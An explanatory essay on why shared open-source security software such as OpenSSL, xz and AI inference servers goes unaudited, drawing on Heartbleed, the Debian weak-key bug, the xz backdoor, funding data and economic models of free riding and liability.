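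Automated tools missed the bug too. A static analyser examines source code for likely faults without running the program. Many analysers look for reads past the end of a block of memory, a well-known kind of fault. Miller, Kupsch and colleagues (2016), in *Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis*, ran several analysers on the vulnerable version of OpenSSL, and none found Heartbleed. GrammaTech tried its own analyser, CodeSonar, as soon as the news broke, and it also missed the bug. The company's *Finding Heartbleed with CodeSonar* attributes the failure to the long and indirect paths through the code.

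Carvalho and colleagues summarise James Kupsch and Barton Miller's 2014 explanation for these failures. OpenSSL is written in C, where a program often refers to a block of memory only by its starting point and has to track the length separately. The heartbeat code reached the message through several such references, which made the correct length hard to follow. OpenSSL also kept blocks of memory for reuse, so an analyser could not easily connect where the program obtained a block to where it misused it.

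The message filled only part of its block, so an analyser couldn't determine where the message ended from the size of the block. Finally, many analysers track data from outsiders until the program appears to have checked it. OpenSSL decrypted each message and verified that nobody had altered it on the way. An analyser could treat this as a check that the contents were safe, even though an attacker can encrypt a message that contains a false length.

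Wheeler explains that programmers mostly write tests to confirm that correct input gives the correct result, and OpenSSL always handled well-formed heartbeat messages correctly. Tools that measure how much of the code the tests run don't help, because they can't detect a missing check.

Another method, fuzzing, feeds a program large amounts of malformed input and watches for crashes. Heartbleed made the server read memory it shouldn't have, but didn't damage anything, so there might be no crash. Testers can place a forbidden area of memory beside each block, so that reading too far crashes the program. Carvalho and colleagues believe this would have revealed the bug, though it makes testing much slower. Codenomicon found Heartbleed with a new extension to its fuzzing tool.

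At least one existing static analyser could also have found Heartbleed. Wheeler cites a report that CQual++, a free tool, detected it without special settings. The report came from an unnamed person at a government laboratory, who called the tool somewhat difficult to run and interpret. The bug was hard to find with common tools, but someone with enough time or money could have tried the less convenient methods available at the time.

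Neglect had also made the bug harder to find. If companies had paid the developers to simplify OpenSSL, the analysers and human readers might have been able to follow the code. Free riding on maintenance can therefore make code harder to audit.

It is also unclear whether any earlier auditor had read the faulty lines. Hudson and Salz don't specify which parts of OpenSSL the outside auditors examined. Durumeric and colleagues observe that Heartbeat attracted little attention before the bug became public and that hardly anyone used it, although OpenSSL enabled it by default. An auditor with limited time might reasonably have started with the encryption itself. Carvalho and colleagues add that people rarely report searches that find nothing, so someone may have searched this code without leaving a record.

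### Why Google looked in 2014

*How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014) reports that Mehta found the bug while "going through the [Secure Sockets Layer] stack line by line", as he told an Australian podcast. Google had about as much to lose as any user of OpenSSL, so under Varian's model it was a likely candidate to do the audit. But by then the bug had been in released versions for two years, and Google had been exposed to it along with other users.

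Mehta said he looked mainly because people had found serious bugs in similar software, one in Apple's code in February 2014 and one in a library called GnuTLS in March. He found Heartbleed on March 21, within weeks of that news. A few weeks of an engineer's time was a trivial expense for Google compared with what an attacker might have stolen, so the desire to let somebody else pay is a poor explanation for the delay. Mehta's account fits the explanation that a serious bug had come to seem more likely. He also thought encryption had become more important since Snowden's revelations.

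Codenomicon's discovery supports the idea that something had changed. Mehta found the bug about 737 days after the faulty version was released. At a steady rate of one discovery every 737 days, the chance of another in the 17 days before the public announcement would be about 2%. This rough estimate would be wrong if others had found the bug earlier and kept it secret, though Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of attacks before the announcement in records of internet traffic from four sites. Increased interest in this kind of software, or better tools for testing it, would make two discoveries so close together less surprising.

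For the first ten days, Mehta's audit was of little use to outsiders. Google fixed its own servers on March 21. CloudFlare, which handles traffic for many websites, received a private warning on March 31, and the OpenSSL team learned of the bug a day later. Durumeric and colleagues describe the secrecy as part of responsible disclosure, the practice of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready. The secrecy also meant that Google benefited from its audit before its competitors did.

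Google may have waited until 2014 to audit the code because it judged the risk small, or because it assumed that the many researchers interested in OpenSSL had already checked it. Or it may have audited the library earlier and missed the bug. Mehta said he didn't know why the bug had taken so long to find.

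## What money and attention changed after Heartbleed

In the weeks after Heartbleed became public in April 2014, OpenSSL's code, licence and user base hardly changed. But people who relied on the library learned how little attention it had been getting, and some of its largest users started funding it. The aftermath is evidence about both free riding and the belief that someone else has checked, although the news and the money came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

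### A fund from the largest users

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit consortium that supports Linux and other shared software, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) in response to Heartbleed. At least twelve companies promised $100,000 or more a year for three years, according to TIME's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft Plan $3.6M for Open Source Projects After Heartbleed Bug*. Five more, including Adobe and Huawei, had joined by the end of May, when the Linux Foundation (2014) announced the first grants. A committee of the paying companies chose to fund OpenSSL, the remote-login program OpenSSH and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in step.

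For OpenSSL, the CII commissioned an audit and paid two developers, Stephen Henson and Andy Polyakov, to work full-time for three years. Both were already maintaining the library. Donations paid for two more developers. Steve Marquess had asked for steady salaries like these when contracts were going unfilled. According to the Linux Foundation, the CII also made possible the team's first meeting in 15 years.

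A hundred thousand dollars a year is trivial for Google or Microsoft, so cost alone doesn't explain why they hadn't paid it in 2013. Heartbleed raised their estimate of the risk. The CII also gave each company somewhere to send the money and showed it that its competitors were paying too. In Varian's model, a company with a large enough stake audits alone, whatever its competitors do. But seventeen companies shared the cost, and some may have joined mainly because staying out would have looked bad.

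### What Walden measured

Walden used OpenSSL's public records to measure what changed, up to the end of 2019. His method, called regression discontinuity, fits one straight line to the months before a cutoff date and another to the months after it. If the lines don't meet at the cutoff, the gap between them is the estimated effect of whatever happened then. The equation is

y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c) + ε

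Here y is the measurement in month t, and c is the cutoff. D is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from then on. α is the level just before the cutoff, and τ is the jump at the cutoff. β₁ is the slope before the cutoff, β₂ is the change in slope after it, and ε is the difference between the measurement and the line.

Walden compared measurements of the code from the 25 months before and after February 2015, because the OpenSSL team spent the first ten months after Heartbleed recruiting, writing policies and planning, and only then began large changes to the code. Project activity increased immediately after Heartbleed, so he compared it over the 50 months before and after April 2014.

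| Measurement | Just before the cutoff | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (recorded changes) per month | 46 | 169 |
| People who wrote commits, per month | 7 | 21 |
| Size of the code, in statements | 113,341 | 101,081 |
| Deepest nesting of one block of code inside another | 13 levels | 7 levels |
| Average cyclomatic complexity | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, fell by only 7% at the cutoff. But it had been rising slowly before then, and afterward it fell month after month, continuing past 2016. The team also deleted 315 files in the 25 months after Heartbleed, many of them for obsolete computers or insecure old protocols. These changes should have made later audits easier, since tangled code had helped to hide Heartbleed from automated tools.

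Some of the other figures are less impressive than they look. Nesting fell in the month when the team reformatted all its code, so part of that drop may reflect tidier layout rather than simpler logic. Walden first chose the February cutoff by looking at the graphs, which makes a sudden jump more likely to appear, though the team's blog posts confirm that the clean-up began then. The method also assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued, which is hard to check without a similar library for comparison.

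### Why more reported flaws can be good news

By Walden's count, people reported 66 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL in the roughly sixteen years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it. Of the 91 reported during the busiest period, 2014 to 2016, only five were in code written after Heartbleed. The rest had already been in the library, many of them for years.

The number of reports depends on how many flaws a library has and how hard people look for them. Suppose a library has 100 flaws, and people find and fix 7% of the remaining ones each year. They report seven in the first year, and about 80 are left after three years. If they search harder and find 30% a year, they report 30, then 21, then 15, and about 34 are left. Anyone who judged the library by its yearly reports would think it had become more dangerous, even though people had fixed about two-thirds of its flaws.

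From 2017 to 2019, vulnerability reports fell to 7.3 a year, close to the 7.0 a year in the four years before Heartbleed. The drop could mean that fewer flaws were left or that researchers had lost interest. The first explanation is more likely, because the average severity score also fell, from about 5.5 out of 10 in the four years before Heartbleed to 4.2, and the project was still running automated tests. Walden concludes that the number of known vulnerabilities is not a useful indicator of a project's security.

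These reports also show that once people searched in earnest, they found more than 80 old flaws in OpenSSL in under three years. That weakens the idea that the flaws had survived mainly because they were hard to see, although better tools also helped. Sixteen of the vulnerability reports name the technique that found the flaw, and all sixteen name fuzzing. Nine of these credit OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source projects.

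The audit that the CII commissioned accounts for little of the increase. The Open Crypto Audit Project carried it out in 2016 and reported several potential bugs, including two that might have let an attacker run code, but only one published OpenSSL vulnerability is credited to its team. The developers may have fixed other problems without publishing a separate report for each, and an audit can also help by pointing out weak areas.

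### Money or attention?

Money and attention both arrived in the spring of 2014, so Walden's graphs cannot show which of them mattered. His history of the project contains a few clues about timing.

Coverity Scan is a free service that runs a static analyser on open-source code. From 2006 until January 2009, OpenSSL's developers mentioned fixing bugs it had found. They next mentioned it on May 5, 2014, a month after Heartbleed and more than three weeks before the CII announced its grant. In July the project began to require a core team member to approve every change. Neither step needed much money. The developers had not used the free tool for five years, or at least left no record of using it, and they returned to it when OpenSSL was under public scrutiny.

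The large clean-up, by contrast, began only after the project had grown from two main developers to fifteen members, four of them paid to work full time. This suggests that attention was enough to restart checks that took little effort, while rewriting the code required paid staff. But the timing isn't conclusive, because the developers may already have expected funding in May, when many companies were promising help.

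Another case comes closer to isolating the effect of attention. In early 2015 Werner Koch, who maintained the encryption program GnuPG, was going broke. According to the Linux Foundation, the CII gave him $60,000, and a month later he raised more than $100,000 in about a week as Facebook, Stripe and others responded to appeals. GnuPG had not had a flaw like Heartbleed, and its value to these donors had not suddenly risen. They probably hadn't known that Koch was short of money. That fits a bystander's mistaken belief better than deliberate free riding, though the donors were funding a maintainer, not an audit.

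### What pays for OpenSSL now

In a 2023 blog post, OpenSSL called the CII's three years of salaries a short-term measure and said that contracts for particular features had not produced a reliable income either. OpenSSL had eight corporate sponsors and some smaller donors, but their support varied too much from year to year for the project to hire anyone.

Support contracts had been OpenSSL's main source of income since 2020. Just over 70 were active in 2023, and they paid for eight consultants to work full time on engineering, management and administration. A customer gets technical help, support for old versions that the project has otherwise retired, or the right to put its own name on OpenSSL's certificate under FIPS, the US government standard. OpenSSL can refuse all of these to a company that doesn't pay, so companies can't free ride on them. Economists call such goods excludable.

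In 2024 OpenSSL divided its work between a Foundation for non-commercial users and a Corporation for commercial ones, which makes it easier to compare fundraising and support contracts as sources of income. The OpenSSL Foundation (2024) said that December that it was spending its reserves to expand and would depend almost entirely on fundraising. Its communities manager said in a talk, *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed*, that support contracts had turned out to bring in money (Ericson, 2026). The OpenSSL Corporation (2026) reported that support contracts had supplied all its revenue in 2025, that 86% of customers had renewed, and that it had 21 staff. It closed the year near break-even.

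The money has changed who does the reviewing. OpenSSL publishes figures for everyone who worked on the project in 2025:

| Group | Share of commits | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL's own organisations | 49.9% | 71.8% |
| Other companies | 29.5% | 26.0% |
| Individuals | 20.6% | 2.2% |

Individuals wrote a fifth of the changes but did almost none of the reviews. This fits the earlier extension of Sacks's model, which suggested that unpaid contributors prefer visible work. But the project's rules provide a simpler explanation. A change needs approval from people with an official position in the project, and few spare-time contributors hold one.

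Support contracts also lead developers to work on what customers will buy. Before Heartbleed, that was mostly certification and new features, and the FIPS certificate is still a major reason to sign a contract. According to the OpenSSL Foundation's first annual report, Alpha-Omega paid for another audit of OpenSSL. Alpha-Omega is a fund, backed by large technology companies, that gives grants for open-source security. Contracts can keep a staff employed, but OpenSSL had dozens of paying customers and still relied on a donation for an audit whose benefits nobody could be made to pay for.

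### Does money buy security elsewhere?

The Atlantic Council's *O$$ security* (2024) looked for a link between funding and security in the 1,000 most popular packages on each of two registries, npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. One program searched for signs that each project had received money through channels such as GitHub Sponsors, which lets users pay developers, or Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of its business customers. A second program, Scorecard, rated each project from 0 to 10 on how well it followed good security practices.

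Python projects with certain kinds of funding scored about a point or more higher than unfunded ones. On npm, sponsorship of a whole project was associated with a higher score, but sponsorship of individual developers made no apparent difference. Projects with several funders tended to do better than projects with one.

This doesn't establish that the money caused the higher scores. Well-run projects may be better at attracting sponsors, as the Atlantic Council acknowledges. Some of the link is also automatic, because Tidelift requires the projects it pays to publish a security policy, and Scorecard gives points for a file containing one. A project could also pay for a thorough audit, fix everything the auditors found and get no extra points.

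Tidelift's own data at least tracks projects over time. It paid the maintainers of 26 projects to improve parts of their Scorecard ratings, and over twenty months their scores rose steadily while those of other projects stayed level or fell. The group was small, Tidelift didn't fully describe its methods, and it had paid directly for what it measured. Still, 55% of the maintainers were undecided about continuing this work without the money or unlikely to continue. Some maintainers will do the work unpaid while others need payment, as with the workers in Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment.

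Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has spent far more than the CII's original $3.6 million. *Building a Method* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate such funding, reports €39 million for more than 110 projects since 2022, or roughly €350,000 each. The contracts cover anything from new features to clearing backlogs of bugs, so the total doesn't show how much went to looking for faults.

In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026), who works for the agency that runs the Fund, estimated how its money affected the projects that received it. She used synthetic control, which combines unfunded projects into a comparison that followed the same course as the funded ones before the funding, then measures how far the two diverge afterwards. Funding led to more commits, proposed changes and newly opened issues (reports of bugs or requests). It had no detectable effect on releases or on the number of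 contributors or closed issues.

These results are better evidence of cause than the Scorecard comparison, but they measure activity, not security. More open issues could mean that people were finding more problems, as in OpenSSL after 2014, or that maintainers had more work than they could handle. Payment may also change why people contribute. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) warns that payment can alter the balance between paid and voluntary work, so some of the paid work might replace work volunteers would have done.

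The results of money spent directly on audits are easier to trace. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges audits, spent $2.8 million on auditing and administration in 2025. OSTIF (2026) lists 16 critical or high-severity findings and 34 of medium severity, all of which the projects fixed. If the figures cover the same audits, each of the 50 findings cost about $56,000. That is more than most individual users would pay, but very little compared with the damage a flaw like Heartbleed can do. Nobody knows how many of the 50 flaws someone else would soon have found for free.

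The sums remain small for the amount of code involved. The *Alpha Omega Annual Report 2024* (2025) puts Alpha-Omega's grants for that year at nearly $4.5 million, some of which helped staff security teams at ten organisations. At OSTIF's cost per finding, the whole amount would have paid for about 80 serious or medium findings.

### Records that others can reuse

Another remedy is to let projects reuse each other's audits. Mozilla's tool cargo-vet does this for programs written in Rust. It checks whether somebody the developers trust has audited each outside package they use, and it keeps the audits in a file that other projects can import. Packages that nobody has audited go on a list of exceptions, so developers can see which code they are using without an audit.

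Shared audit records address both free riding and the belief that someone else has checked. A company that has audited a package for its own use can publish the result with almost no extra work, and the next company can spend its effort on something else. The list of exceptions corrects the belief that someone else has checked, because it shows which popular packages have no audit.

Records can also keep auditors from duplicating one another's work. OSTIF's audit of OpenSSL, published in 2019, focused on a new version of the TLS standard and on changes to the random number generator, and found two flaws before the release. But people may trust a record too much, because a careless audit looks as reassuring on file as a careful one. In Cymek's experiments, second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time on each image.

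Crowdfunding helps when many users would each pay a little but none would pay for a whole audit. The TrueCrypt appeal worked this way, and the Open Crypto Audit Project grew out of it. But in the same week that the CII chose that group to audit OpenSSL, TrueCrypt's website began to display a warning to users, as Threatpost reported, and its anonymous developers abandoned the program. The auditors finished in 2015 and found no deliberate back door, but they did find flaws. The original developers had left by then, so fixing the flaws was left to people who had made their own versions of the program.

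AI models are reducing the cost of searching for flaws. In the earlier example, a thousand users who each valued a working library at 0.5 did no auditing when a unit of auditing cost 1. If AI cuts that cost to 0.1, one of them will do about 1.6 units, and the chance of failure falls from 100% to 20%. But a maintainer still has to decide whether each report is real, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. cURL's maintainers ended their bug bounty because poor AI-generated reports were taking up their time. Even if every report were correct, a single volunteer could fix only so many, and attackers can use the same models to search for unfixed flaws.

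### Making someone liable

Varian considers a more forceful remedy, which is to fine whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply. Suppose that user 1 can audit at the lowest cost, and that a failure would cost all the other users a total of L. If user 1 must pay a fine of L whenever the system fails, their expected payoff becomes

v₁·P(F) − L·[1 − P(F)] − c₁·x₁

and they go on auditing until (v₁ + L)·P′(F) = c₁. That is the point where the work should stop for the group as a whole, because v₁ + L is what reliability is worth to everybody. (Varian's paper prints a plus sign before the fine, but his result requires a minus.) With a thousand users who value reliability at 10, the fine would be 9,990, and the amount of auditing would rise from 2.3 units to the ideal 9.2.

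Under strict liability, the payment goes to the victims instead of the state. Varian notes that people who expect full compensation have no reason to be careful, and that overly generous payments could even make them want to be harmed. This matters for software because users have to install the fixes. Strict liability also fails where reliability depends on the least careful person. In that case, courts should set a standard of due care and hold liable only those who fall short of it.

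The maintainer of open-source code can often audit it with the least effort because they know it, but they may earn nothing from it. A volunteer facing a fine of 9,990 would stop publishing. Most open-source licences also supply the code "as is", which protects contributors from liability. Lawmakers have therefore looked to the companies that sell products containing the code, as Sharma proposed.

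Suppose the thousand users are split evenly among ten such companies, and each company must cover its own customers' losses. Each company then has 1,000 at stake, and one of them will do 6.9 units of auditing while the other nine free ride. This is less than 9.2 units, but it closes two-thirds of the gap and cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 0.1%.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, follows a similar logic but relies on regulators' fines rather than payments to victims. It makes manufacturers responsible for the security of products with digital elements, including their open-source components. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell whoever maintains it and share the fix if it has written one. This relieves maintainers of some of the extra work they face as flaws become easier to find. Volunteers who publish code outside any business are exempt,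 and organisations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines.

The act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since September 2026, but most of its other duties begin in December 2027, so it is too early to tell whether it leads to more audits. Much will depend on what regulators accept as due diligence when a company adds a free component to its product. The act's preamble suggests checking that the component receives regular security updates and has no publicly known vulnerabilities, though OpenSSL would have passed the second check the day before Heartbleed was announced. The preamble also lists further tests as a possible step.

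## Why combinations of components have fewer auditors than the components

A company can check every component in its product, as the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble suggests, without checking how the components behave together. Heartbleed was a fault inside one component, so an audit of OpenSSL alone could have found it. The Log4j flaw, by contrast, came from the library's connection to JNDI.

A component normally has at least one maintainer, but a combination often has only users. Some of them don't know they are using it, because transitive dependencies are installed without anyone choosing them. Combinations also far outnumber components. Twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and if people use three versions of each component, the 190 pairs become 1,710. Most components in a product never exchange data with one another, but somebody has to work out which ones do.

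### What auditing a combination is worth

Auditing a library helps everyone who uses it, but auditing it together with a particular login program helps only the people who run both. In the earlier example, one company with a large stake audited a library, and a thousand small users who each valued it at 0.5 benefited for free.

Now suppose that ten of the small users combine the library with a second one, and the company does not. The combination is worth only 0.5 to each of the ten, so none of them will audit it, and they have no large user to free ride on. It is worth only 5 to all ten together, so even if they cooperated perfectly, they would stop after about 1.6 units of auditing. If only two people used it, the best amount of auditing would be zero. Some combinations therefore go unaudited because an audit would cost more than it is worth to all the users together, not because of free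 riding.

In Varian's model, ten identical users do as much auditing as a thousand, so having few users does no harm in itself. But users differ in practice, and a small group is less likely to include someone with an unusually large stake or unusual skill. If one user in a thousand is able and willing to do an audit, a library with 10,000 users almost certainly has at least one such person, while a combination with 50 users has about a 5% chance.

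A single company also has many combinations to check. Suppose a dangerous fault would cost it 1,000, and each of the 190 pairs of components in its product has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing one. Like the earlier company with a thousand components, it won't find any single audit worthwhile. But the chance that at least one pair is dangerous is 1 − 0.999^190, or about 17%. A test of the finished product covers many pairs at once. If it had an 80% chance of catching each fault, it would reduce the chance that a dangerous fault remains from 17% to about 4%, which is worth about 136 to the company. Testing the whole product can therefore be worthwhile even if auditing individual pairs isn't, but only for somebody with a large stake in that product.

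Users may also assume that auditing each component is enough to audit the combination. Tools like cargo-vet record audits package by package, so a user who sees that every package has been audited can feel reassured about a combination that nobody has checked.

### Two lines of code in Debian

A Linux distribution combines thousands of free components into a complete operating system. Volunteers produce Debian, and several other distributions, including Ubuntu, build on it. According to *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008), a Debian user reported in April 2006 that Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors in running programs, was giving warnings about OpenSSL. The warnings came from the code that generates the random numbers OpenSSL uses to make secret keys.

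OpenSSL computes its random numbers from a pool of unpredictable data. Two nearly identical lines of code mixed data into the pool. One could be removed safely, and OpenSSL already had a setting to switch it off for debugging. The other mixed in the unpredictable data that the rest of the program had collected, and without it the random numbers were easy to guess.

Kurt Roeckx, a Debian developer, considered removing both lines. He wrote to OpenSSL's development mailing list that he had "no idea what effect this really has" and asked for opinions. Ulf Möller replied from an OpenSSL address that he was in favour of removing them if it helped with debugging. Debian removed them and put the altered version into its test distribution on September 17, 2006. It announced the fault almost twenty months later.

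After the change, only the process number, which Linux gives to each running program, still varied from one run to the next. This left 32,767 possible login keys of any given type and size (Cox, 2008, *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*). An attacker could generate the complete set of web server keys in hours or days (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009, *When Private Keys are Public*).

Both sides had some reason to think the other had judged the change. Roeckx had asked the experts and received an encouraging answer. Möller had answered a question about debugging, and as Edge points out, it probably wasn't clear that Roeckx was asking on Debian's behalf or planned to change what Debian shipped. Cox read the exchange as about the released code until a reader pointed out that it could equally be about a temporary change for debugging. He thinks the OpenSSL developers probably replied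 without opening the file, and that a proper review of the old and new versions side by side would likely have exposed the mistake.

OpenSSL's Ben Laurie blamed Debian. In *The perils of security tools*, Laurie (2008) argued that distributors should send their changes to a component's developers instead of altering their own copy, and that his team would have laughed at this change and then explained what was wrong with it. But Edge found that the address Laurie wanted Debian to use was not in OpenSSL's documentation, while the project's website described the list that Roeckx used as the place to discuss development.

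Free riding explains little of this, since Roeckx did ask about the change, and opening the file would have taken Möller only a few minutes. A mistaken belief that someone competent had considered the change fits better, though we can't tell from the e-mails what either man was thinking. The combination also had enough users to justify an audit, since everyone who ran Debian or Ubuntu had it. But people who audited OpenSSL's own release could not have found the fault, because it was only in Debian's version. In *ssl security desaster*, a 2008 discussion on a Debian mailing list, one participant fairly objected that a single incident is weak evidence about the quality of Debian's changes in general.

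Testing one computer wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Cox could think of no plausible test that would have caught it, because the numbers on any one machine looked perfectly random. The trouble was that other machines produced the same ones. If all 32,767 keys are equally likely, the chance that at least two of n servers share a key is about

1 − e^(−n(n−1)/65,534)

The chance that at least two affected Debian servers would share a key is 0.1% with ten servers, 50% with 214 and 98% with 500. Organisations with hundreds of Debian servers could therefore have found the fault by comparing their keys, but they had no particular reason to do so.

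*I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is a system administrator's account of noticing the problem in 2007, while setting up virtual servers. More than half of those running the new Debian release had the same login key. His installation script ran the same steps every time, so the program that made the key usually got the same process number and produced the same key. When he investigated, he changed the steps slightly and the duplicates stopped. He gave up and replaced the keys, though the new ones were as easy to guess as the old ones if he made them on the same servers. He told nobody at Debian because he hadn't understood what he had found. The cause could have been Debian, OpenSSL, the login program, the virtual machines or his own script, so it wasn't obvious whom to tell.

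Luciano Bello finally identified the fault in 2008, also by accident. According to a chat log that one of Cox's readers posted, Bello needed many prime numbers and kept getting some of the same ones.

### A compression library in the login program

OpenSSH is a free program for logging in to a computer remotely. It does not directly use the free compression tool xz or its library, liblzma. But in early 2024, the OpenSSH server loaded liblzma on Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora.

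The login server came to load liblzma, a compression library, through a bug fix. Many Linux systems use a program called systemd to start other programs and keep them running. According to Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution, systemd sometimes failed to detect that the login server was already running and restarted it endlessly. In 2017 Red Hat fixed this by having the login server notify systemd when it was ready. The notification code was in a library called libsystemd, which loaded liblzma because it could also read compressed logs. The login server therefore loaded liblzma too, although it never read those logs.

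OpenSSH's developers knew about the proposed notification. A Red Hat developer, jjelen (2016), had offered them the code in *Add systemd notify code to to track running server* and copied in Debian's maintainer. A year later Cerny (2017), who worked at the Linux company SUSE, was still trying to persuade OpenSSH's Damien Miller. Miller had replied that he didn't understand the problem and suggested an existing option instead. The distributions kept the change in their own versions. In *A backdoor in xz*, Debian's maintainer, cjwatson (2024), said he deferred to OpenSSH's developers on a lot of things, but they weren't the ones trying to make OpenSSH work with the rest of Debian.

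Meanwhile xz had one main maintainer, Lasse Collin, who described it as an unpaid hobby and said he had little time and long-term mental health problems. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) recounts how somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful changes for months, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version of xz with a hidden backdoor. On systems where the login server loaded the library, the attacker could have run commands without logging in. Distributions such as Arch Linux and Gentoo had not added the notification code to OpenSSH, so their login servers did not load the library.

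The engineer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor on March 28, about five weeks after its release. He had noticed that logins on test versions of Debian were using too much processing power. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. Valgrind, whose warnings had led Debian to alter OpenSSL in 2006, was also showing errors. Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, first suspected Debian's package and then traced the problem to xz itself.

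An audit of xz alone might have found the backdoor, but the auditor would have needed to examine the release files too, because part of the backdoor was missing from the public repository. The combination mattered more for how much damage the backdoor could do. Somebody deciding which libraries to audit would have ranked a compression tool low unless they knew that login servers loaded it, and they couldn't have learned that from OpenSSH's own code, which didn't mention xz.

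A few people had looked at the connection. Replying to Freund, a developer known as Solar Designer (2024) said that half a year earlier he had changed his own version of the login server to load libsystemd only in a separate process that exits after sending the notification. He didn't want all those libraries staying in the server's memory. This protected only people who used his version. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, systemd's developers were also about to stop loading liblzma by default, as part of a general effort to make systemd depend on fewer libraries.

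### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software, which teams of people build from modules that other people may have written. For a fault in a combination of components, the argument can run like this:

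1. Several people's contributions together caused the harm, and no one contribution would have caused it alone.
2. People are answerable for a harm only if they could reasonably have foreseen it or had a duty to check for it.
3. None of the contributors could reasonably have foreseen it.
4. Nobody had a duty to check the whole.

If all four premises are true, nobody is answerable for the harm. This differs from diffusion of responsibility, which concerns how responsible people feel. Even if every contributor felt a strong duty towards their own component, there could still be nobody responsible for the combination.

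The Debian fault doesn't satisfy the third premise. Roeckx knew he didn't understand the code he was changing, and Laurie's rule, "never fix a bug you don't understand", was hardly new. Möller could have asked what the change was for, and others could have required a review. Financial Cryptography's *Case study in risk management* (2008) found failings at several levels and on all sides. Several people were therefore partly answerable, rather than nobody. Thompson himself thought officials could remain personally responsible for their part in a shared decision.

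The argument is more convincing for the connection between xz and the login server. The attacker is responsible for the backdoor, but the people who created the connection each made a defensible decision. Red Hat repaired a real fault, systemd's developers put related functions into one library, and OpenSSH's developers declined code they saw no need for. Whether anyone should have examined the resulting connection depends on the fourth premise.

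### Companies that own the whole

The best objection to the argument is that its fourth premise is often false. Distributors, cloud providers and large integrators own whole combinations, and customers pay them to make sure the parts work together. They also have the large stakes that the ten small users lacked. Sharma argues that software vendors profit most from the open-source code in their products and are in the best position to identify and fix it.

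Vendors and distributions do check much of how components work together. Red Hat, for example, found and fixed a conflict between systemd and the login server. Companies have a strong incentive to catch such faults, because customers complain when a server keeps restarting. Distributions also test new versions before most users receive them. The backdoored xz had mostly reached only pre-release versions of distributions when Freund found it, although nobody had planned his investigation.

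But the same repair gave the attacker a way into the login server. Red Hat's engineers needed the notification to work, and it did. Security auditors would also have had to check what else libsystemd loaded. By 2024 the login server in Red Hat's distribution loaded more than two dozen libraries. Difficulty is a poor explanation for leaving the connection in place, because one participant in the discussion with cjwatson estimated that the functions OpenSSH needed would take five to ten lines of code each. Within months, OpenSSH's *Call for testing* for version 9.8 announced a notification that did not need libsystemd. Ubuntu also removed the library from its login server, noting that having fewer dependencies was better.

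Some combinations of components have an owner but no paying customers. *The Debian/Ubuntu SSL bug* (Jones, 2008) quotes Greg DeKoenigsberg's account of asking a colleague, after the Debian fault, what would prevent a similar mistake in Fedora, the free distribution that Red Hat supports. The colleague didn't know and asked him the same question. DeKoenigsberg was confident, however, that Red Hat's paid distribution had safeguards.

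Customers also change what they buy. If a distributor tests a system of 20 components and a customer adds five more, the customer creates 110 new pairs that the distributor has not tested. A company that builds a product on top of that system adds more pairs, whether it uses libraries or AI models and tools. Sharma notes that there may be several vendors between the original developers and the final user. She writes that vendors send maintainers long questionnaires about their security practices and disclaim all warranties to customers. A vendor that manages to pass liability to both maintainers and customers has less reason to test the whole system, even though the vendor owns it.

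The response to Debian's weak keys suggests that many owners don't check even for a known fault. Installing the corrected OpenSSL was not enough, because keys made with the faulty version remained weak wherever people had copied them. Starting four days after the announcement, Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily and found weak keys on 751 of them. Almost six months later, 30% of those 751 servers were still using weak keys. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' keys, kept issuing certificates for weak keys long after the fault became public.

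*The Debian OpenSSL bug and other Public Private Keys* (Böck, 2024) reports that in early 2024 hundreds of organisations were still signing their e-mail with keys from Debian's faulty version of OpenSSL. They included Cisco, Oracle and GitHub, which could easily have afforded to check. On the day it announced the fault, almost sixteen years earlier, Debian had promised a free tool for detecting the weak keys.

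## Shared AI software and datasets

Companies that run AI models depend on free software much as websites depended on OpenSSL. One example is the inference server, a program that loads a trained model and answers users' requests. A large model often runs on several machines, so the server must pass data between them.

In 2024 Oligo Security, a company that sells software for detecting attacks, found a security flaw in Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications on AI models. Llama Stack received data in pickle, a Python format for storing and sending data. Pickled data can include instructions, which the receiving computer carries out as it unpacks them, so an outsider who could send the server a message might take it over. Meta fixed the flaw that October by switching to a format that holds only data.

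Oligo then found nearly identical code in five other servers. It published the whole pattern in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

| Server | Developed by | State in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | An open-source project begun at UC Berkeley | New engine unaffected, old one not repaired |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | Fixed in May 2025 |
| Max Server | Modular | Fixed in June 2025 |
| SGLang | An open-source project | Incomplete fixes |
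| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft, for research | Not fixed |

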